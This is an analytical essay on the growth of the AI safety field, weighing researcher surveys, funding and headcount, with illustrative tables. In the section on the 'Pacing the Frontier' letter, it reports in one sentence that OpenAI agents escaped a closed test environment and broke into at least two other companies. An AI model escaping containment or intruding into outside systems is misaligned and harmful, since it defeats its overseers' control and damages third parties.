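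Support for safety research rose sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 respondents already thought society should prioritise research on reducing AI's risks. Grace and colleagues found that the share wanting more had grown since then, reaching 72 per cent in 2024. It had grown only slightly since 2022, so most of the increase must have come before ChatGPT. One commenter on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) was encouraged to see researchers "so much more favorable toward AI safety research now than in 2016".

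By 2023, researchers had come to expect very capable AI much sooner, but they didn't think it any more dangerous. That year, when two widely signed public statements warned about advanced AI, the average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The average answer to the direct question about extinction barely changed, from 15.7 per cent in 2022 to 16.2 per cent in 2023.

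The median answer to the extinction question then doubled in 2024, from 5 to 10 per cent, but the average rose only to 18.3 per cent, so opinion changed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed minds can move the median a long way. If 52 of 100 people say 5 per cent and 48 say 10 per cent, the median is 5, but it doubles if three people switch from 5 to 10.

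The 2024 survey is also the latest large one, and its answers were more than 18 months old when it was published. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small online poll from October 2026 by the news site Cybernews. Almost 40 per cent of its 103 respondents wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent preferred slower progress and 34 per cent preferred faster progress. Even if the Cybernews respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly 10 percentage points, so the poll doesn't show that opinion has changed.

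### Who answers

In 2023, 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. In 2024, the response rate was 10 per cent, from 19,874 invitations. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that 95 per cent of those who answered one question in 2023 reached the end. It also looked at people who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's, so committed safety researchers can't be the reason for that figure.

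A moderate response bias also wouldn't change the finding that most researchers want more safety research. If people who want it were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, the 72 per cent in the 2024 survey would correspond to a true share of 56 per cent.

AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey, so its surveys probably under-represent company researchers. This is the more serious gap for a history of the field, because these researchers are closest to the largest safety teams and their views may well differ from those of academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than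 company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

### Wanting more research and doing it

If the researchers invited in 2024 shared the respondents' views, about 14,300 of them wanted society to give safety research more priority. McAleese's 2025 list had about 600 technical FTEs, or one for every 24 supporters. At the lower share of 56 per cent, there are still more than 18 supporters for each FTE. Many people on his list don't publish at these conferences, so the ratio of supporters to FTEs among conference authors is probably higher.

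Much of this gap is unsurprising. AI Impacts asked what society should do, and a person can think the country needs more nurses without wanting to become one. Its definition of safety research was also broad, covering any AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing risks. Examples included making models easier to interpret and policy research on how the public could benefit from AI. Some respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, but their answers did not differ significantly.

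The respondents' worries suggest that many had such wider problems in mind. In 2024, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. AI Impacts criticises that survey for its 4 per cent response rate, but the two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance when asked about it even if it isn't the first concern that comes to mind.

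Answers to a set of questions about alignment come closer to explaining why so few people moved. In 2023 AI Impacts showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system will do exactly what people ask for, which may differ from what they want. About 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

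That last judgment matters most for a career, because researchers already have a subject and have a reason to leave it only if the new one looks better. A doctoral student who thinks alignment is important and unusually hard might even avoid it, since they need results within a few years. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years, so some may have thought the work could wait.

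Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. More than half thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The rough estimates below apply the percentages to the approximately 20,000 researchers invited in 2023.

| | People | Share of those invited |
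|---|---|---|
| Want safety research to have more priority | 14,000 | 70% |
| Have a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines | 2,100 | 10% |
| Technical safety FTEs worldwide, 2022 | 300 | 1.5% |

The bottom row is based on the assumption that every safety researcher was on AI Impacts' list, which is certainly wrong, and people with a particular interest were probably more likely to respond. Even so, the number of machine learning researchers who might seriously have considered moving was much closer to 2,000 than to 14,000. Compared with that smaller pool, a field of 300 looks less like a sign that researchers lacked conviction.

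### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all working at companies that build frontier models. Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

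The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This goes further than the research priorities in the 2015 open letter, but it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down now. Someone who expects the tools will never be needed could still sign as a precaution.

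Signing also didn't require anyone to change jobs. McAleese's 2025 list has 90 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Even if the true number were 270, because he had missed two thirds of them, and all 270 had signed, they would make up only about 20 per cent of the signatories. The other 80 per cent would have worked on something else or at another company, and most of them presumably kept building the systems they wanted governments to be able to slow.

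Signing without leaving the job isn't necessarily hypocritical. A signatory may think that leaving would achieve little because someone else would take the post, or that only governments can slow every company at once. Still, more than a thousand statements of concern may not have added anyone to the safety headcount. Signing was also probably less risky than criticising an employer normally is, because senior executives signed too.

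### What people say about their own choices

In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

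Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in early September. His stated reason was that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." (NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*).

Nanda stayed in his post and Coxon left his because both feared the same disaster. Rising concern could therefore increase or reduce the number of safety researchers at companies, depending on whether staff think they can do more good inside. Those who leave to campaign may also move from the technical count to the non-technical one, which would look like a shortage of technical recruits.

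These accounts seem sincere, but they are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledged that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that members of safety teams were over-represented. People also seldom tell an interviewer that they took a job for the salary. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

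Questions about what people would have done otherwise are more useful because the answers are less flattering. When MATS asked its fellows, nearly all of them new to the field, whether they would have come without pay, about two thirds did not say yes. Money must have affected whether many of them could come, however worried they were about AI.

### Early entrants, latecomers and professors

Machine learning researchers' combined forecast stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022, while Todd's rough figures for safety groups rose from 30 to 100 researchers. A general change of mind about timing among machine learning researchers therefore can't explain why people entered the field before 2022. Early entrants disagreed with most of their colleagues, came because someone offered them a post, or both. Members of the small strategy groups of 2016, who worked for little or no pay, came because they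 disagreed. Both reasons could apply to many of the people hired with the larger grants of the following years.

The general shift in opinion after 2022 makes it easier to attribute new researchers' entry into the field to their beliefs, at least those about AI timelines, but harder to test that explanation. A student who applied to MATS in 2024 had seen ChatGPT, had read about the public warnings and could expect a stipend, and would have had trouble saying which mattered most.

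Established researchers face a different choice from students because professors such as Russell and Dietterich could start safety projects while keeping their posts. McAleese's list misses many academics like them, so the gap between belief and action is somewhat smaller than it appears from his headcount. However, the AI Impacts surveys include few veteran researchers. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

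### The people nobody asks

Interviews with safety researchers leave out everyone who considered moving into the field but didn't.

| | Very worried about AI | Not very worried |
|---|---|---|
| Moved into safety | 100 | 20 |
| Stayed in other work | 2,900 | 6,980 |

The full table suggests that worry partly explains the field's growth, since very worried people were nearly 12 times as likely to move as the others. But 97 per cent of the very worried stayed, so something else must also have decided which 100 of them moved. It could have been a grant, a nearby mentor or not having a mortgage. A study that interviewed only the 120 people who moved could overstate the role of worry, because it would find that 83 per cent were very worried but miss the worried people who stayed. AI Impacts does survey people who stayed, but its published questions are about AI, not why respondents chose their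 jobs.

A job can also change what people believe. Suppose 90 of the 100 employees of a safety organisation call AI a grave danger. Perhaps all 90 thought so when they applied, or perhaps 45 did and their colleagues persuaded the rest. A survey taken today would give the same result either way. Either process could explain the divide between company and academic researchers in the 2025 interviews. People who expect explosive progress may choose to work at the companies, or people may come to expect it after they join. Company researchers may also know more, since they see systems before the public does.

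Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern among researchers in general. Those who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates of it. This might be because reading about the risk makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried read more about it.

Separating these possibilities requires questioning the same people repeatedly about both their views and their work. The 2019 survey included 49 of the 2016 respondents, far too few to study career changes. At the rate in the invented table, even a panel as large as the 2024 survey would contain only about 19 people who moved.

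## Money, belief and headcount set side by side

The table below combines the best available figures for 2014 to 2026. Almost every entry differs in scope, so two entries in a column are comparable only if they cover the same thing. The last column gives the year by which machine learning researchers, as a group, estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. A dash marks a year without a usable figure.

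| Year | Technical safety researchers | Money for AI safety | Even chance of machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | $1.75m spent, whole field | – |
| 2015 | At most 30, from one person's memory | $3.28m spent, whole field | – |
| 2016 | 11 to 14, four main groups | $6.56m spent, whole field | 2061 |
| 2017 | About 30, safety groups | $10.5m forecast, whole field | – |
| 2018 | – | – | – |
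| 2019 | – | $40m in grants, effective altruist donors | 2060, separate survey |
| 2020 | About 50, full-time | $10m to $50m spent worldwide | – |
| 2021 | Under 100, full-time | – | – |
| 2022 | About 300 FTEs | $125m in grants, four funders | 2060 |
| 2023 | – | $80m in grants, same funders | 2047 |
| 2024 | – | $81m in grants, same funders; $168m committed by Coefficient, including security and field-building | 2042 |
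| 2025 | About 600 FTEs | $351m committed by Coefficient | – |
| 2026 | – | Over $1bn in commitments expected by Coefficient | – |

Growth rates are most reliable when calculated from a single source. Spending rose about 3.7 times from 2014 to 2016. McAleese's technical headcount roughly doubled from 2022 to 2025. Coefficient's commitments doubled from 2024 to 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. These periods barely overlap, so nobody can compare consistent measures of money and people over the same years.

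The recent trend in funding also depends on the source. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) own totals for all causes as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. SFF's giving fell in 2025, when Coefficient's doubled. McAleese had put SFF's AI safety grants at $30 million in 2023 and $13 million in 2024. If two thirds of SFF's own totals went to AI safety in both years, the four-funder total would be about $72 million in 2023 and $95 million in 2024, which is a partial recovery rather than no change.

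Figures for 2026 are even less certain. An earlier edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecast that Longview would give $350 million that year, and a later one cut the forecast to $200 million. By late September the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes but had paid out less than $200 million.

The belief column is the most consistent of the three, but the people answering changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 21 per cent of 1,634 authors from two conferences responded in 2016. AI Impacts widened its survey from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023, the same period in which the date moved 13 years earlier. By 2024 the response rate was down to 10 per cent. Some of the apparent change in belief may therefore come from the change in respondents.

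The 2019 date comes from *Forecasting AI Progress*, which asked 296 researchers about machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than doing every task. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

There is no comparable survey for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 62 per cent for the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Such an event would fall far short of extinction, and the institute's panel is a different group of people.

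### Money per researcher

Dividing funding by headcount roughly shows whether the number of researchers grew as fast as the money. The figures below use 604 researchers for 2025 and 34 for 2016, which comes from applying McAleese's older growth rule to his 2025 list.

| Year and type of money | Amount | Per technical FTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, all AI safety work | $6.56m | $193,000 |
| 2016, technical research only | $4.66m | $137,000 |
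| 2025, two Coefficient funds, including policy | $409m | $677,000 |
| 2025, Coefficient's technical, security and field-building grants | $351m | $581,000 |
| 2025, Coefficient's technical team only | $157m | $260,000 |

Money per researcher rose 3.5-fold in nine years on the broadest count of funding, but 1.9-fold when only technical research is counted, before adjusting for inflation. The difference is this large because governance, security and field-building made up 62 per cent of the money in 2025 but only 29 per cent in 2016. Excluding field-building removes slightly too much, since McAleese counts the training programme MATS as technical.

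The number of researchers matters just as much. McAleese's 604 includes 90 people at four AI companies and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose salaries Coefficient presumably doesn't pay. Excluding them leaves 464 researchers, and the technical team's $157 million comes to $338,000 for each. But $157 million is the amount the team committed. If it paid out each of its 2024 and 2025 grants evenly over two years, recipients got about $102 million in 2025, or $219,000 per researcher. Other funders supported many of the same people, so this still doesn't measure what a researcher cost.

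The only researchers anyone counted in 2016 were the 11 to 14 at the four main groups. Using that count, technical money per researcher would be about $373,000 in 2016 and 30 per cent lower by 2025. The 2016 figure is too high, because it includes the universities' money but not their researchers. Still, the available figures don't establish that money had grown much faster than the number of researchers by 2025.

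### Three episodes

Money and belief moved differently in each of the main episodes, which makes the order of events more informative than the totals.

| | Money | Stated belief | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Up sharply | Open letter; no earlier survey | More university projects from 2016 |
| 2022 to 2023 | Main funders' grants down by about a third | Date 13 years earlier | Applicants up; no headcount |
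| 2025 to 2026 | Up steeply | No comparable survey | MATS applicants level; no 2026 headcount |

The Future of Life Institute's grants explain much of the new university research in 2015, but MIRI and the companies grew with other money. Some grant winners, such as Stuart Russell, believed AI safety mattered before they received the grants. Belief also helped to bring in money, since the open letter helped to prompt Musk's gift. A shortage of senior researchers explains the least, because more promising teams applied than the original budget could support.

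The collapse of FTX is a better test, because money fell while concern about AI rose. Losing grants seems to have hurt people without an employer much more than those with a university or company salary. Fewer technical groups started in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) held back grants because it was short of money. But Google DeepMind's safety teams kept growing, and the number of safety papers at major conferences more than tripled the following year.

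Rising belief is consistent with the larger number of applicants in 2023. It is a weaker explanation for 2022, when applications to the LTFF doubled although machine learning researchers' forecasts had hardly changed since 2016. The plentiful grants available for most of that year are a simpler explanation, unless the new applicants belonged to a worried minority too small to show up clearly in surveys of the whole profession. Rising belief did not cause the loss of FTX's money, but it could also have increased both funding and headcount in 2023, when the British government and OpenAI paid for new posts.

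By Wentworth's account, grantmakers had money left over in the years before the collapse. In mid-2023 they were short of it. A shortage of senior staff therefore fits the earlier period better, and the main limit had apparently changed within about a year.

Small grants could still have large effects during the shortage. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes a $143,000 grant from August 2023 that allowed the research group Timaeus to start. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant. In this case, the money clearly came before the jobs. However, Manifund chose this example while raising funds, and projects that failed because they lacked a similar grant would be much harder to find.

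Belief in AI risk may also have motivated the Timaeus grant. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was one of the four people who awarded it. In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he already held a similar view in 2023, his concern led to the grant that created the jobs.

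For 2025 and 2026, the best-supported link is that funders' beliefs influenced their funding. In 2025 Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrived within a few years, and Coefficient made its largest commitments the next year. Public warnings such as Hubinger's can't have caused all of those commitments, because Coefficient had already committed $352 million in August.

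The effect on headcount is much less clear. McAleese's last headcount came too early to show it, and applications to MATS stayed level while funding rose steeply and concern probably rose too. Unless other programmes absorbed the additional interest, this is some evidence against the idea that either money or belief draws people into the field.

A shortage of senior staff is the explanation that best fits this last period. Employers and funders both reported one, and it would explain how commitments could multiply without a similar rise in the number of researchers. If headcount kept growing at its earlier rate, the field had perhaps 730 to 790 technical FTEs in September 2026. Coefficient's expected $1 billion would then come to about $1.3 million per FTE, more than twice the comparable figure for 2025, though recipients will spend much of that money in later years. A rapid wave of hiring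 in 2027 would count against the shortage explanation.

### How the series depend on each other

Comparing money with headcount is less useful for companies, because their spending estimates are calculated from the number of safety researchers. These estimates made up 24 per cent of the 2016 total from AI Impacts.

If grants stay at $80 million a year while company safety teams grow from 50 people to 100, at an assumed $600,000 each, estimated funding rises from $110 million to $140 million and the field grows from 300 people to 350. The extra $30 million is just the 50 additional people multiplied by the assumed $600,000.

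Funders also consider the number of researchers when deciding how much to give. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese said he counted the field because additional work is worth more in a neglected area. By that reasoning, a low headcount is an argument for more funding. Todd gave his estimate of 100 researchers to counter the idea that the field was already saturated. Funders can also respond to a supply of good candidates, as Coefficient did when it made part of Resolution's grant depend on how well hiring went. An analyst who assumed that funding always comes before hiring would credit such grants with hires that had led to the funding.

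Even the belief figures depend partly on grants. The FTX Future Fund listed a $250,000 grant for AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers. Researchers may have changed their minds in years when nobody paid for a survey.

Back-casting can also hide the effect of losing a funder. For example, it could miss the drop in a hypothetical group that started in 2020, had 20 researchers in 2022, lost half of them when a funder collapsed, and then recovered.

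| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Straight line from one person in 2020 | 13 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Present size since founding | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Both of McAleese's rules remove the loss completely, and extrapolation has the same weakness. In a reply to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese extended his 2022 total of 400 technical and non-technical workers by a year and a half at his model's growth rate of 28 per cent a year, which gives about 580 people for early 2024. He suspected that the true number was higher because academic research had grown faster. The combined table leaves the figure out because it rests on the assumption that FTX's collapse did not affect growth, which we would need a 2024 headcount to test.

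### Why a regression would fail

A regression could try to explain the number of researchers each year with an equation:

researchers = *a* + *b* × money + *c* × belief + error

Here *b* is the number of researchers that an extra $1 million adds if belief stays the same, and *c* is the number that a one-point rise in belief adds if money stays the same. The equation has three unknowns, but 2016 and 2022 are the only years with figures for researchers, money and belief, so the real data can't determine a unique solution.

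Filling the gaps to get about ten years of data wouldn't solve the problem, because money and belief have mostly risen together. A hypothetical field shows why this matters.

| Year | Money | Belief score | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | $20m | 2 | 200 |
| 3 | $30m | 3 | 300 |

These numbers fit perfectly if each $1 million adds ten researchers and belief has no effect. They fit equally well if each point of belief adds 100 researchers and money has no effect, or if each $1 million adds five and each point adds 50. Another ten years of the same pattern wouldn't show which explanation is right, because money and belief would still change in proportion.

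Real series don't move in perfect step, but they can come close. The uncertainty in *b* follows from this formula:

variance of *b* = *s* / (*n* × *v* × (1 − *r*²))

In the formula, *s* is the variance of the errors, *n* is the number of years, *v* is the variance of money, and *r* is the correlation between money and belief. With ten years and a correlation of 0.95, *n* × (1 − *r*²) is 0.98, so the ten years provide about as much information on the separate effect of money as one year would if money and belief were uncorrelated. The margin of error for *b* is 3.2 times as wide as it would be without the correlation.

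Delays make this worse. A grant might lead to a hire in the same year or up to three years later, and a person who becomes worried about AI might also take up to three years to change jobs. With 16 combinations of delays to try on ten data points, and one point lost for each extra year of delay, some combination would probably fit well by chance.

The most useful year to study would be 2023, when money and belief moved in opposite directions, but nobody counted the field's researchers that year. Filling the gap with a back-cast figure would test McAleese's growth rule instead of the effect of money. Nobody has counted senior researchers annually either, so a regression would have to leave out one of the four explanations.

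### Records that could separate money from belief

The most useful data would be the start and end dates of each researcher's jobs and the dates on which their employers received grants. Suppose groups that relied on the FTX Future Fund hired 12 people in the year before its collapse and 6 in the year after, while similar groups with other funders hired 12 and then 15. Rising concern about AI should have affected both sets of groups, so the difference between a fall of 6 and a rise of 3 would suggest that the fund's grantees hired about nine fewer people because they lost the money. This estimate would be too high if the other groups had hired people whom the grantees could no longer pay, so the records need to follow individuals from job to job.

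AI Watch, a public database of people in the field, comes closest to such a record, but most positions in its June 2024 version had no end date.

Another comparison is between grant applicants just above and just below a funder's cut-off. The two groups are likely to be similar in ability and equally worried about AI, but only those above the cut-off get the money. If many more of the funded applicants than the unfunded ones are working on AI safety two years later, the grants are probably the reason.

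A recent funding round by grantmaking.ai, a programme run under Manifund, would suit this kind of study. It received 581 applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. The other 58 endorsed applicants are a natural comparison group, especially if the reviewers' scores show who came closest to getting a grant.

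The round is too small to settle much by itself. If 60 per cent of the funded applicants later worked full time on safety and 40 per cent of the comparison group did, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Combining ten rounds of this size would reduce the margin to about 7 points. Researchers would also need to find out which applicants got money elsewhere, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai and may have funded some of the rejected applicants.

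Some unfunded applications are a poor comparison for funded ones. In 2026 SFF's evaluators recommended some projects that the organisation running its grant rounds then did not process. The round had been contentious, and if the dropped projects were the more controversial ones, they could fare differently from the funded projects for reasons other than money.

The LTFF raised its standard at the end of 2022, so some people it rejected in 2023 would have received a grant a year earlier. But they also applied after ChatGPT came out, so comparing them with successful applicants from early 2022 would again mix up the effects of money and belief.

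Cut-off studies include only people who applied, so they measure the effect of money on people who were already interested. People who turned down a job offer could help explain why interested candidates stay out. Their offers rule out two common reasons for not joining the field, which are that employers don't think a candidate is good enough or have no post to fill.

MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and 108 people accepted, so 18 presumably declined. If those 18 were as worried about AI as the people who accepted but had better-paid alternatives, they probably declined because of pay. If they had similar alternatives but were less worried, belief is the more likely reason. Eighteen people are too few for a reliable answer, so several employers would have to combine their records. They would also need to ask about AI risk on the application form, because people may adjust their views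 to match a job they have already chosen.
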